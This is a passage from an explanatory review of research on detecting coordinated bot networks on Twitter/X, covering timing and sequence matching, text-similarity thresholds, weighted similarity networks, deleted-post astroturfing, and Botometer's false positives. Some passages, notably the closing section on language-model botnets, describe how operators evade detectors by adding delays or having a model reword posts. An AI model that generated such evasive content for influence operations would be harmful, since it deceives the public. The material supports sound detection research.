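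A researcher can test whether a shared event explains matching activity by watching the same accounts on an ordinary day. Scheduling software is another innocent cause. Many businesses set their posts for exactly nine o'clock, so matches at irregular times are better evidence than matches on the hour. Matches in actions that no public event would prompt are stronger still. Chavoshi and colleagues found three accounts with almost identical activity for more than 11 weeks, which also gave up their handles to other accounts within the same hour. They found another pair whose activity over 18 hours looked unrelated until they examined only the deletions, which matched perfectly for part of that time. Matching deletions can also be innocent, because strangers may use the same service to remove their old posts. Many of the accounts in the study deleted something every 600 seconds, which might be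 the setting of a popular tool.

### The same actions in the same order

An operator can defeat a comparison of times by adding long random delays. The delays don't change the sequence of actions, which is all that a method called digital DNA compares. *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016) introduced the method, a year before the same team published *Social Fingerprinting*.

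The method turns each account's history, up to 3,200 posts, into a string with one letter per action. For instance, A could stand for an ordinary post, C for a reply and T for a repost. Here are three short histories:

| Account | Actions, oldest first |
|---|---|
| P | TTATCTAA |
| Q | CATTATCA |
| R | ACTTAACT |

P and Q both contain the unbroken five-letter run TTATC. The longest run in all three is TTA. A program can find such runs quickly even in thousands of long strings. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019) explains that the time it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the input.

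The next step is to find the longest run shared by at least two accounts in a set, then by at least three, and so on. The run cannot get longer as the number of accounts rises. In both of the bot groups the team studied, its length dropped suddenly when the number got close to the size of the group. An analyst who sees such a drop in a mixed set can set a cutoff there and, without any labelled examples, treat the accounts that still share the long run as suspected bots.

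One group consisted of 991 accounts that had reposted the candidate in Rome, and the other of 464 accounts that advertised products on Amazon among many harmless posts. Two postgraduate students labelled the bots by hand, and a third person settled their disagreements. The students agreed well about the Rome accounts but much less about the Amazon ones. They judged only half of the accounts that had reposted the candidate to be bots, so reposting alone was not suspicious.

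For comparison, the researchers needed accounts that certainly belonged to people. They sent questions to random Twitter users and kept the 3,474 who answered. This gives reliable labels, but it selects people who reply to strangers, and replies are one of the actions that such a string can record. The bots in Rome never replied to anyone, so the method might be worse at separating them from quiet users who also seldom reply.

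Ordinary accounts can also match because their activity is repetitive. Someone who uses Twitter only to repost has a history of TTTTTT, which will match the history of any other such person for hundreds of letters. To rule this out, a researcher can ignore runs with little variety, or check whether the two accounts reposted the same things. It also helps to add a second alphabet that encodes what each post contained, as the 2016 study did in another experiment. If two accounts share a long and varied run in both alphabets, the match is much harder to explain as two people having similar habits.

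### Nearly the same text at nearly the same time

Researchers who look for copied text, as *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* did on Japanese-language X, have to decide how similar two posts must be, how close in time, and how often this must happen. In *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots*, Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues (2020) worked through these choices with 720 million posts by Greek-speaking users from January 2016 to December 2018.

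They divided the number of words that two posts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and counted the posts as copies if the result was at least 70%. Suppose two posts both contain the eight words "free football tips for tonight click here now", followed by different links. They share eight of ten distinct words, or 80%, and count as copies. If one post also says "today" instead of "tonight", they share seven of 11, or 64%, and do not. The measure tolerates a changed link, which spammers often use, but an operator can escape it by rewording the copies, which is easy with a language model.

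The researchers compared posts within ten-minute windows, starting a new window every five minutes so they would not miss copies on either side of a boundary. They also tried windows from two and a half to 20 minutes on a month of data. They found more pairs with longer windows, but processing time rose from two hours for the shortest to 34 hours for the longest.

This produced 3.7 million copying events (given in the study's abstract as over a million). They involved 71,669 accounts, far too many to all be bots, since most people occasionally post the same joke or headline as someone else. To remove ordinary users, the team kept only accounts that had posted at least 100 times in a year, with copies making up at least 5% of their posts. That left 15,433 accounts over the three years, and further filtering reduced them to 1,850 that repeatedly posted the same things as others at nearly the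 same time.

The team then drew a network in which accounts were linked if one had copied another, and looked for dense groups. Some had clear signs of a common origin that the search had not used:

- One group had taken the names of Greek universities. The accounts were created on the same date, had similar profile pictures and linked to websites built from one template.
- Another group combined the names of football teams with the word "bets". These accounts also had a common creation date, repeated the same spelling mistakes and led to the same website.
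- Nineteen accounts had women's names and stock photographs of young women. They sent 272,000 posts through an application that linked to the website they were promoting.

The 19 accounts are the strongest case because an application tied to one website is much rarer than a public tool. Whoever disguised the accounts forgot about the field that names the application.

For the other accounts, automatic news posting is a serious alternative explanation. Services such as IFTTT, dlvr.it and Hootsuite can post every new headline from a website to a user's account. Two strangers who choose the same website will publish identical text within minutes of each other, day after day. Both accounts are partly automated, but different people run them. Shevtsov and colleagues found that many of the copied posts in their data came from such services. They conclude that the 1,850 accounts were wholly or partly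 under the control of "the same software", which is compatible with many separate people using one service.

To judge whether accounts that post the same text share an operator, a researcher can look for the text's original source. If the accounts copied a public news feed, that feed may be their only connection. They are more likely to share an operator if they repeat a misspelling that appears nowhere else, or all promote a website that nobody else links to.

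Other detectors gave only limited support. Of the 1,850 accounts, 436 were gone by the time of the check. Botometer scored 595 (42%) of the remaining 1,414 above the middle of its scale. DeBot's archive contained just seven, perhaps because it collected mostly English-language posts. Because the three methods look for different things, the Greek accounts could still be bots despite the low overlap, which shows how much a count of bots depends on the method.

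### Shared content and similarity networks

Timing, sequences and text are all ways of saying that two accounts have something in common. Pacheco and colleagues, whose case studies in Hong Kong and elsewhere came up earlier, put them into one general procedure:

1. Choose a trace that independent users would seldom share, such as links, images or reposted messages.
2. Make a graph with accounts on one side and items on the other, and draw a line from each account to every item it shared.
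3. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, and link the accounts by that score.
5. Discard all but the strongest links.
6. Treat accounts that are still connected, directly or through others, as a cluster.

As an example of the third and fourth steps, accounts A and B might both share links 1, 2 and 3, while account C shares links 1 and 4.

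| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accounts that share the link (*n*) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight, ln(3/*n*) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The usual score is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the item-by-item products of the two accounts' rows, divided by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Without weights, A and C score 1 ÷ (√3 × √2), or 0.41, because they have one link in common. A and B score 3 ÷ (√3 × √3), which is 1, the maximum.

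The score of 0.41 between A and C comes entirely from link 1, which all three accounts shared, so it is no reason to connect them. Weighting each link by ln(3/*n*), where 3 is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the link, corrects for this by giving link 1 a weight of zero. A's row becomes 0, 0.41, 0.41, 0 and C's becomes 0, 0, 0, 1.10. The two rows no longer overlap, so A and C score 0, while A and B still score 1.

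In a real dataset, few items are shared by every account, so popular items get less weight but still count. Among 300,000 accounts, a link shared by 1,000 of them has a weight of 5.7, and a link shared by three has a weight of 11.5. This weighting is called TF-IDF, and search engines have long used it to keep common words from dominating their results.

Cosine similarity depends on the proportions of what accounts share and ignores the amount. An account that has shared only one link scores the maximum of 1 with every other account that has shared only that link. In their study of posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria, Pacheco and colleagues avoided this by excluding accounts with fewer than ten reposts. They found two groups, one reposting messages in support of the organisation and the other messages against it.

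The last two steps also need caution. A rule that keeps the strongest 0.5% of links will always keep some, even in a dataset with no coordination. As a better test, Pacheco and colleagues suggest that future work shuffle the connections between accounts and items many times and see how often chance produces scores as high as the real ones. Clusters can also include accounts that have nothing in common, because if account A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster.

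Rarity weighting helps with viral posts but can make small communities look suspicious. If forty people from one village all share stories from its local newspaper, the method gives their links a lot of weight because almost nobody else shares those stories. Shuffling doesn't solve this, because the villagers' similarity isn't due to chance. A researcher would have to look at what the items are, how soon after one another the accounts post them, and whether the accounts also share unrelated material. Living in the same village wouldn't explain why thirty accounts post about the same casino and the same diet pill as well as the village news.

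Some traces, such as accounts passing handles among themselves, are suspicious enough to need less filtering. People sometimes innocently take a handle that someone else has given up, but that makes it hard to explain why a handle would move repeatedly through the same small group. Pacheco and colleagues also found 7,879 accounts that shared handles this way. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the same handle within five days. In another cluster, six accounts shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides.

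Another search matched identical sequences of hashtags, so it could link accounts even when their wording differed. An operator may vary the wording but still need the same hashtags to reach the same audience. The search linked accounts that used at least five different hashtags in the same order on the same day, and found 1,809 of them around the 2018 US midterm elections. However, campaigns often give supporters a list of hashtags to copy, so the search can also link genuine supporters, as it did in the large cluster from the gun-control app. To exclude such cases, a researcher has to look for a public appeal or an app that the accounts' owners chose to use.

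### Following a scam from one bot to the next

Wright and Anise started with a few known bots, whereas the methods above search a large dataset for groups. In May 2018 they noticed accounts that copied the name and picture of a well-known cryptocurrency account and replied to its posts with a link to a fake giveaway. They searched for typical features of these replies and found 7,250 bots at first and 12,000 by the end of June.

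The searches showed what the bots posted but not how they were connected, so the researchers crawled outwards from a small set of them:

1. They listed the accounts that each bot followed and noticed that many bots followed the same ones, which they called hubs.
2. They collected the followers of every hub and checked whether each follower was also posting the scam.
3. For every new bot, they listed the accounts it followed and repeated the process.

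This added about 2,600 bots. The researchers also looked at who had liked the scam posts. Some accounts did nothing except like such posts, to make the giveaway look popular. The researchers found more scam bots by checking everything these accounts had liked, and continued the crawl from there. In total they found at least 15,000 bots.

The crawl had to be narrow because Twitter allowed only 15 requests for follower lists every 15 minutes, far too few to map the whole platform. Twitter also provided no official way to look up who had liked a post, so the researchers used an undocumented one.

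Wright and Anise describe a three-tier structure of scam bots, the hubs they followed, and the accounts that liked the bots' posts. The hubs may not have belonged to the botnet. Wright and Anise suggest that the bots may have followed randomly chosen real accounts to look normal. If so, thousands of innocent people followed the same hubs, and without the check on what accounts posted, the second step would have included them.

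That check establishes that an account took part in this kind of scam, but not who ran it, because other criminals can copy a successful scam. The bots formed two separate clusters, one in which the accounts mostly followed hubs and one in which they followed one another. The main evidence linking the clusters is that the same accounts liked posts from both, but this could also happen if separate operators bought likes from the same seller. The bots changed tactics over the summer, for example by inserting unusual characters and slightly altering the stolen pictures. A researcher could test whether both clusters made each change on the same day, which would help to show if they had the same operator.

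### Trends made from deleted posts

Some operators delete the evidence. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes a technique that was common in Turkey. A large group of accounts posted a chosen phrase at the same time, surrounded by random words, and deleted the posts soon afterwards. Twitter's trending list did not take deletions into account, so the phrase kept trending after the posts were gone. Anyone who clicked on it saw only posts from people who had joined in or wondered what it meant.

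A researcher who searched for the phrase the next day would also have found nothing unusual. The team instead used an archive of Twitter's 1% stream, which included notices of deleted posts. Only about five posts from a burst of 500 would appear in the sample, but they would still stand out because they all combined random words with the same phrase and were quickly deleted. The team found over 19,000 fake trends and more than 108,000 accounts that had promoted them. These trends made up at least 20% of the top ten worldwide.

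An initial burst of posts, their rapid deletion and their meaningless text together rule out a real trend much more firmly than any of the three alone. Real trends also begin with a burst, and people delete posts for many reasons, but they do not usually delete them together within minutes, and the earliest posts in a real trend would include ordinary sentences.

Many of the 108,000 accounts belonged to real people and had been compromised, so their owners were not necessarily involved. The owners could go on using them between attacks. Because the profiles, friends and older posts were genuine, a detector that judged each one by these would probably have missed the accounts.

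### Shared links before the 2024 US election

In 2024 a team at the University of Southern California used a similarity network to study posts about the US presidential election. For *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations*, Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024) collected 832,535 posts by 347,535 users in May 2024, using election keywords. The university's announcement, *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Lee, 2024), gives a total of 17.8 million posts from May to July.

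The researchers connected accounts that shared the same links, using the rarity weights and cosine scores from the example above. They then filtered the accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high when an account resembles many others that also resemble many others. Fifty accounts working from one list of links will all score highly, but two friends who share the same articles will score low even though the connection between them is strong.

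The team kept only accounts above the 99th percentile, which left 34. In their earlier tests on known influence operations, a similarly strict threshold had given a precision above 99%. But a percentile cutoff always selects some accounts, and in a network of ordinary campaigners it would select the most central ones. The case for a common controller therefore depends mainly on what the team found when they read the accounts.

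Fifteen of the 34 accounts had the same sentence in their biographies: "Are you tired of fake news? clik on the link below". Several listed the same hashtags in the same order, and two had the same profile and cover pictures. The accounts repeatedly linked to four websites, two of which had identical content. The sites and accounts also promoted the same YouTube channel. All of this material supported Donald Trump or attacked his opponents.

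The misspelled "clik" is strong evidence because the search had used only the links in posts, not the biographies. Fifteen independent supporters are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same sentence. They could have copied it from one another, as members of online groups sometimes do with slogans, but copying explains the shared websites less well. The case is weaker for the other 19 accounts, some of which may have belonged to enthusiastic readers of the same sites. By 20 September X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts.

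The team calls the accounts inauthentic and the activity an information operation, but the network is more direct evidence of coordination than of either. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, are more careful with similar data from the 2019 British election. They describe the accounts as coordinated but decline to call them inauthentic, because they cannot tell from their data. In the American case, the biographies and cloned websites make a common plan likely, but they don't show whether a political group, a foreign government or someone who wanted traffic for a YouTube channel was behind it.

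### Replies to the same person

Accounts can also act together by replying to the same target, whether to harass or support the target or to reach its followers. The replies may all be different, in which case researchers can't find the group by looking for repeated text or shared links. Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, studied this tactic in operations that Twitter had already identified. The targets were mostly news organisations and prominent people such as journalists, politicians and officials.

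The researchers used one classifier to identify posts targeted by an attack and a second to identify which of the accounts replying to those posts belonged to the attackers. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The post classifier scored 0.88 and the account classifier 0.97. The higher score for accounts makes sense because a researcher who already knows that a post is under attack has far fewer accounts to consider.

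A journalist who writes something unpopular may get hundreds of angry replies within an hour from people who have never been in contact with each other. Because the replies arrive in a burst and express the same opinion, they can closely resemble an organised attack. Researchers can check whether the same accounts also reply together to other posts. Accounts with a common controller are likely to target someone else together later, even over a completely different subject, whereas angry readers mostly don't.

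## Controlled or merely like-minded: disputed botnets and false positives

The evidence for most suspected networks is weaker than the Star Wars rectangles. Researchers usually have a group of accounts that differ on average from other accounts. They have to judge whether independent users could differ in the same way, and whether the difference has an innocent explanation.

### The Brexit botnet

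*The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News* (Bastos and Mercea, 2019) reported that 13,493 accounts had posted about Britain's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and then disappeared from Twitter, and identified them as a botnet.

The researchers tracked 39 hashtags and focused on about 10 million posts from 10 June to 10 July. They later looked up 794,949 profiles that had posted about the two campaigns and found that 40,031, or 5%, had gone, become private or changed usernames. Of these, 26,538 were still active under new usernames. The other 13,493 had disappeared, and the paper does not establish whether Twitter or an operator removed them.

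Bastos and Mercea describe combining several published measures of automation to separate bots from people. But all 13,493 deleted accounts ended up in the botnet, so in practice an account qualified by disappearing. The measures served to compare the deleted accounts, as a group, with those that stayed:

| | Active accounts | Deleted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Created in the previous two years | 43% | 83% |
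| Average share of posts that were reposts | 45% | 63% |
| Referendum posts per account | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Averages can't show which accounts were bots, or how many. A group of ten thousand people and a few thousand spam accounts could have produced these figures. The differences also have ordinary explanations. People who join Twitter for one big event are more likely to leave than people who have used it for years, and Twitter suspends many new accounts within weeks. More than half of the deleted accounts had only reposted other people's messages about the referendum, which Bastos and Mercea count as a sign of automation. But the accounts had fewer than five posts each, and many real people who posted so little would have done the same.

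They took the timing as further evidence. The deleted accounts were busier than others before the vote (an average of 4.4 posts against 4.0) and quieter after it (2.4 against 2.6), as if somebody had retired them once they had served their purpose. But some decline was inevitable, since a deleted account can't post, and some of the accounts were still busy between 12 and 15 July, three weeks after the vote.

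The 13,493 accounts made up 1.7% of the profiles. Whether that was unusual depends on how many accounts disappear after any big event. The Euro 2016 football tournament ran on the same dates as the sample, so the accounts that posted about it would have made a good comparison.

The deleted accounts also lacked the daily rhythm of work and sleep visible in other users' posts. This is better evidence of automation, though it doesn't show how much of the group was automated.

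The evidence for a common controller is weaker still. Bastos and Mercea found one set of accounts that reposted ordinary users and another that reposted members of the deleted group, and interpreted them as specialised parts of one botnet. But any popular account with loyal followers produces a similar pattern of reposts. They name @nero as one of the bots at the centre of this activity. That was the handle of Milo Yiannopoulos, a well-known right-wing commentator. Twitter banned him in July 2016, after the referendum, for reasons unrelated to automation, and his followers could have reposted him without anyone directing them.

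The deleted accounts leaned towards Leave, but they also used the word "remain" more often than other users. Either a firm working for both sides or thousands of people with different opinions might explain this.

The university's press release makes a stronger claim than the paper. In *13500 strong Twitter bot army disappeared shortly after EU referendum research reveals* (City St George's, 2017), Mercea calls the findings "clear evidence of strategic communication using bots". The release also contrasts five posts per bot with 1.2 for other users. Both figures appear in the paper, but so does the average of 4.0 for active users (see the table above), which makes the difference look much smaller.

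Bastos was more cautious elsewhere, warning in a conference talk that researchers sometimes mistake genuine, highly active users for bots, according to notes published by snurb.info (2017). Bastos's later book chapter, *Bots and Trolls*, calls the accounts "bot-like" and attributes their removal to Twitter's moderators. The paper's claims about influence were also cautious. The group produced less than 1% of the posts, and only five of its messages set off more than 500 reposts, compared with 237 from active users.

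The 13,493 accounts probably included some bots. The published evidence doesn't justify calling all of them bots, or treating them as one botnet.

### What a Botometer score means

Many studies from the same years used Botometer to decide which accounts were bots. A team at Indiana University launched it in 2014 as BotOrNot. A user enters an account's name, and the program downloads the account's recent activity and calculates more than 1,000 features, such as how often it posts, what kinds of words it uses and how many followers its contacts have. It passes these to a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees trained on labelled examples. In 2019 the examples were 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as human.

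The result is a score between 0 and 1, which the website displayed on a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 0.8 does not mean the account has an 80% chance of being a bot, because that chance also depends on how common bots are among the accounts in question. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, explain that the basic score in effect assumes about half of all accounts are bots. Botometer later added a "complete automation probability", which assumes 15% are.

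Suppose a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance, that an account is a bot when half of all accounts are bots. If only 15% are bots, the starting odds fall from 1:1 to 15:85, and the chance that this account is a bot falls to 41%. If 1% are bots, the chance is 4%.

To count bots, researchers usually collected the accounts that had posted about a subject, ran them through Botometer, chose a threshold and counted every account above it as a bot. The best-known example is Bessi and Ferrara's study of the 2016 US presidential election. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) cites the study's estimate that social bots posted 19% of the election tweets. Because the estimate counts posts, a few very active people misclassified as bots could raise it considerably.

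Researchers also used different Botometer scores as the threshold for classifying an account as a bot. The Pew Research Center used 0.43 for a study of links to popular websites, while Keller and Klinger used 0.76 for a study of German party followers. Botometer's developers warned on their website against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot.

### Why rare bots produce so many false alarms

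Even a detector with a low error rate will mostly flag humans if bots are rare. Take 100,000 accounts, of which 1% are bots, and a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans. It catches 900 of the 1,000 bots, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 humans. Of the 5,850 flagged accounts, only 15% are bots. The same detector looks much better where bots are more common:

| Share of bots | Bots caught | Humans flagged | Precision |
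|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 15% | 13,500 | 4,250 | 76% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

A laboratory test with equal numbers of bots and humans would produce the last of these figures. A researcher who used the detector on real users and counted the flagged accounts would report 5.9% bots when only 1% were bots. If there were no bots, the researcher would still report 5%.

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that counting bots in this way is circular, because choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how many bots there are. This objection is sound for raw counts, but a researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. In the example, that is (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), which gives the correct 1%. The error rates have to be accurate for the accounts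 in question, however. If the detector really flagged 6% of humans and the researcher believed it was 5%, the estimate would roughly double, to 2.2%.

A second, independent test helps much more. If it has the same error rates, it will flag 810 of the 900 bots but only about 250 of the 4,950 humans, raising precision from 15% to 77%. The extra filters in the Star Wars search served the same purpose.

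### Botometer on known bots and known humans

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured Botometer's errors on accounts that were mostly easy to identify as human or bot. They used members of the US Congress and the German parliament as humans and self-declared bots as bots, and added accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. They requested scores every day for three months in 2019 and could analyse 4,134 of the accounts.

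They then calculated how Botometer would perform on a population with 15% bots. At the threshold of 0.76, only 59% of the flagged accounts would be bots, and Botometer would miss about 80% of the bots. When they used only German politicians as the humans, 24% of the flagged accounts would be bots. If 1% of accounts were bots, the error rates from the full dataset would mean that only about 8% of the flagged accounts were bots.

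The scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27% of the self-described bots scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7% of the German politicians. A study that collected its scores on a single day could have got a different list of bots a week later.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the threshold and found one whose account was partly automated, because it automatically shared the politician's Facebook posts. Most of the others had been inactive. The developers also released a new version that performed better overall. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged the improvement and said Botometer could still be useful to researchers who checked its results by hand.

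The test is limited because politicians are unusual users and bots that announce themselves may differ from bots that hide. Its precision figures also depend on the assumed 15%. But hidden bots are probably harder to find than bots that announce themselves, so the low recall is probably not because the test was unfairly difficult.

### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil started with accounts that Botometer had already flagged. Their first case was Keller and Klinger's study, which had reported that the share of social bots among followers of German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold, Botometer classified 270,572 of 521,991 followers (52%) as bots. The followers are unlikely to have changed that much in 20 months, so much of the increase probably came from how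 Botometer scored them.

They sorted the flagged accounts by score and examined every 2,500th, 109 in all. They looked at each account's posts, timing, applications and conversations, and found no bots. More than 20% of the accounts had posted only once, and Botometer gave any new account with a single post a score close to the maximum.

Gallwitz and Kreil next examined a study of vaccine posts, for which Dunn and colleagues had shared a list of 197,971 supposed bots. They selected 132 of these accounts, 11 of which had since been deleted, and judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be humans with no sign of automation. The 116 included a pediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two had been counted as vaccine bots because they reposted an appeal for a dog that needed a blood donor, which contained the word "vaccinations". The other five used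 some automation, for example to post job openings, but none was spreading criticism of vaccines.

Other researchers have had similar results. Gallwitz and Kreil cite a study of the debate over masks in which the researchers labelled 500 users by hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. In another study, only one of 68 flagged accounts was automated.

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) answers these criticisms. Yang and a co-author, Filippo Menczer, had helped to develop Botometer. The paper objects that Gallwitz and Kreil defined bots more narrowly than Botometer's developers, who count any partly automated account, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil labelled accounts as human if they posted news headlines automatically or copied posts from another platform through an app. It also objects that Gallwitz and Kreil treated suspended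 accounts inconsistently.

The definition of a bot affects the number of false positives, but most of the flagged accounts would be false positives even if the doubtful cases counted as bots. Among the 109 party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight that had posted through a game or another social network. If all eight counted as bots, 101 of the 109 would still be false positives. If all 11 deleted accounts in the vaccine sample had been bots, they and the five automated accounts would make up only 12% of the 132.

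Cresci and colleagues have a stronger case against Gallwitz and Kreil's wider conclusions. Gallwitz and Kreil tested one detector, which judges accounts one at a time, and called the field of social bot research "fundamentally flawed". Their tests don't cover methods that compare accounts with one another. They also wrote that they had never seen a credible example of a malicious social bot, meaning an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate opinion. The accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014 seem to fit that description.

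A sample of 109 is also too small to rule out a botnet. If 2.7% of the flagged followers, or about 7,000 accounts, had been bots, there would still have been a 5% chance of finding none in the sample. The sample shows that the great majority of the flagged accounts were human, but Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they give zero as the best guess for the number of bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil also tested Botometer on groups of public figures. In April 2018 it rated 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots, but by May 2019 the figure had fallen to 0.4%. They suspect that the developers had added the members to the training data as examples of humans. Cresci and colleagues reply that social media teams often run such accounts, so researchers can learn little from them about ordinary users.

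### What the classifiers learned

A detector can do well in tests and badly elsewhere if it has learned patterns specific to the test data. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, looked for this problem in the datasets researchers use to train and test bot detectors. For each dataset, they built a decision tree with at most four levels of yes/no questions, which usually did nearly as well as the most advanced methods.

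In one popular collection, checking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The humans were the 3,474 people from the digital DNA study. The researchers had taken them from a project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned an earthquake, though the study described them as random users. In another collection, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy. The team that built that collection had started from verified users and automatically labelled every verified account as human.

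Hays and colleagues then trained a classifier on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. They averaged the share of bots and the share of humans that it labelled correctly, a measure on which guessing gives 50%. The result was between 52% and 57% for six of the ten collections. It was higher for the others, several of which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

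These classifiers used only a few features, such as the numbers of followers and posts, so Botometer, which used a thousand, might have done better. But the classifiers in the earlier *LOBO* experiments used more features and could still miss unfamiliar kinds of bot. Botometer itself later failed to recognise fox8, a botnet that posted text written by a language model.

Cresci and colleagues respond that peculiar datasets are unavoidable because each botnet has its own odd traits, and because nobody can take a random sample of all bots when some are still hidden. They also point out that Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers that learn from labelled examples and ignored methods that look for groups of accounts.

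This explains many of the quirks among the bots, but not the earthquake question, which came from how the researchers had found the humans. In their reply, Cresci and colleagues also concede much of the criticism. They accept that if every botnet has its own peculiarities, a program trained on known botnets will often miss the next one, and they write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem". They recommend checking some of the results by hand and trying several thresholds.

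Hand checks can also be biased. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to think an account is a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A classifier trained on labels from such people could learn to flag their political opponents, and those who check its results might accept them because of the same bias.

### What a suspension shows

Researchers often support their findings by reporting that Twitter later suspended the accounts. Suspensions are useful evidence because Twitter could see data that outsiders couldn't. But Twitter also suspended people for harassment and other offences, and it rarely explained its decisions. A suspension suggests that an account broke a rule, but it doesn't show which rule or whether someone else controlled the account.

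The weight of this evidence depends on how often Twitter suspended similar accounts. Almost a quarter of the new accounts that Cola and colleagues tracked were suspended within 21 days, so a 30% suspension rate would be weak evidence against a network of new accounts but much stronger evidence against accounts that had been active for five years. Within 12 weeks, Twitter suspended 45% of the accounts that DeBot had flagged, but the rate for equally active accounts that DeBot had cleared is missing.

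The suspensions also have to be independent of the research. The removal of the Star Wars bots adds little to the case against them, because it seems to have followed publication. Echeverria and colleagues warn that datasets built from Twitter's suspensions inherit any biases in Twitter's system. A detector trained on them learns to find the bots that Twitter was already catching. An account that hasn't been suspended may still be a bot, as the Star Wars bots showed.

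Disappearance is even weaker evidence than suspension that an account is a bot. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, looked up 5,000 accounts that people had once checked with Botometer, half of which had vanished from the 1% stream of public posts after the check. By August 2026, X had suspended 11.0% of the vanished accounts and 13.3% of the rest. Many of the vanished accounts still existed but had stopped posting or posted less. Across the whole sample, more accounts had been deleted or deactivated (17.2%) than suspended (12.1%), which is a further reason not to treat the missing Brexit accounts as bots.

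### When the public suspects bots

Elmas, who works at the Indiana University centre that runs Botometer, had access to its records of who had looked up which accounts. The records covered September 2020 to June 2023 and contained 251 million queries, most of them from programs working through long lists. Elmas removed anyone who had made more than 500 queries in a day, or more than ten too quickly for a person to read the results. This left about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts.

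The accounts people checked with Botometer were older than other active accounts and had more followers, with a median of 591 against 154. They were also more likely to post about politics, cryptocurrency or products for sale. Many people regard a username made of a name and a long number, the kind Twitter generates automatically, as the mark of a bot, but only 9.6% of the checked accounts had one, compared with 8.8% of other accounts. People rarely checked Korean pop fans, who often post heavily and repetitively. They may have been reacting more to what accounts promoted than to how automated they looked. Botometer's users, who mostly checked English-language accounts, may also have seldom come across these fans.

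Most suspicion was scattered, and 85% of the accounts were checked only once. Elmas defined a spike as at least five people checking the same account on one day, and found 1,859 spikes involving 801 accounts. The largest came on 5 August 2022, when 217 people checked Elon Musk's account. He was then in a legal dispute with Twitter over how many bots it had. That October, Musk blamed a "bot attack" for an unfavourable result in a poll on peace terms for Ukraine. Later that month, people checked the same group of Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of a Ukrainian presidential adviser. The timing suggests that public accusations influence which accounts people suspect, although Elmas could not observe people's motives.

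The suspicions had some basis. The median Botometer score was 0.35 for all checked accounts and 0.63 for those with a spike. X had suspended 22.3% of the accounts with a spike by August 2026, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. The difference remained after Elmas allowed for scores, followers, number of posts and political content. But the people who checked an account may also have reported it to Twitter, in which case the suspensions would partly reflect their suspicion.

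Users could also classify accounts themselves on Botometer, and 5,710 did. Most who chose "human" did so because the account was their own or belonged to someone they knew. Those who chose "bot" or "cyborg" more often cited evidence such as the rate of posting. About a quarter of the explanations for "cyborg" mentioned coordination with other accounts, which is hard to detect by scoring one account at a time.

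## Botnets that post text written by language models

The Star Wars bots posted fragments of novels and the bots in Rome quoted famous people, because a simple script cannot write original posts. A language model, which is a program trained on a very large amount of text, can write a new passage in response to an instruction, called a prompt. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone who could write a short script could have a model write posts for thousands of accounts.

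### What generated text changes

An operator who wants 500 accounts to praise a politician can use a script to send a language model the same prompt 500 times and get 500 different wordings instead of copies of one sentence. Suppose one account posts "She always answers honestly, which is refreshing" and another posts "Refreshing to see a press secretary this honest". These posts share one of their 14 distinct words, or 7%, so the 70% rule that Shevtsov and colleagues used on Greek posts would not match them.

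Language models also make it practical for bots to reply to strangers' posts. Scripts could already reply with a stock phrase, but a model can generate a reply on the post's subject. An account with no followers can then reach the readers of a popular one. These replies are scattered under thousands of other people's posts, so a researcher who collects posts by hashtag will miss most of them.

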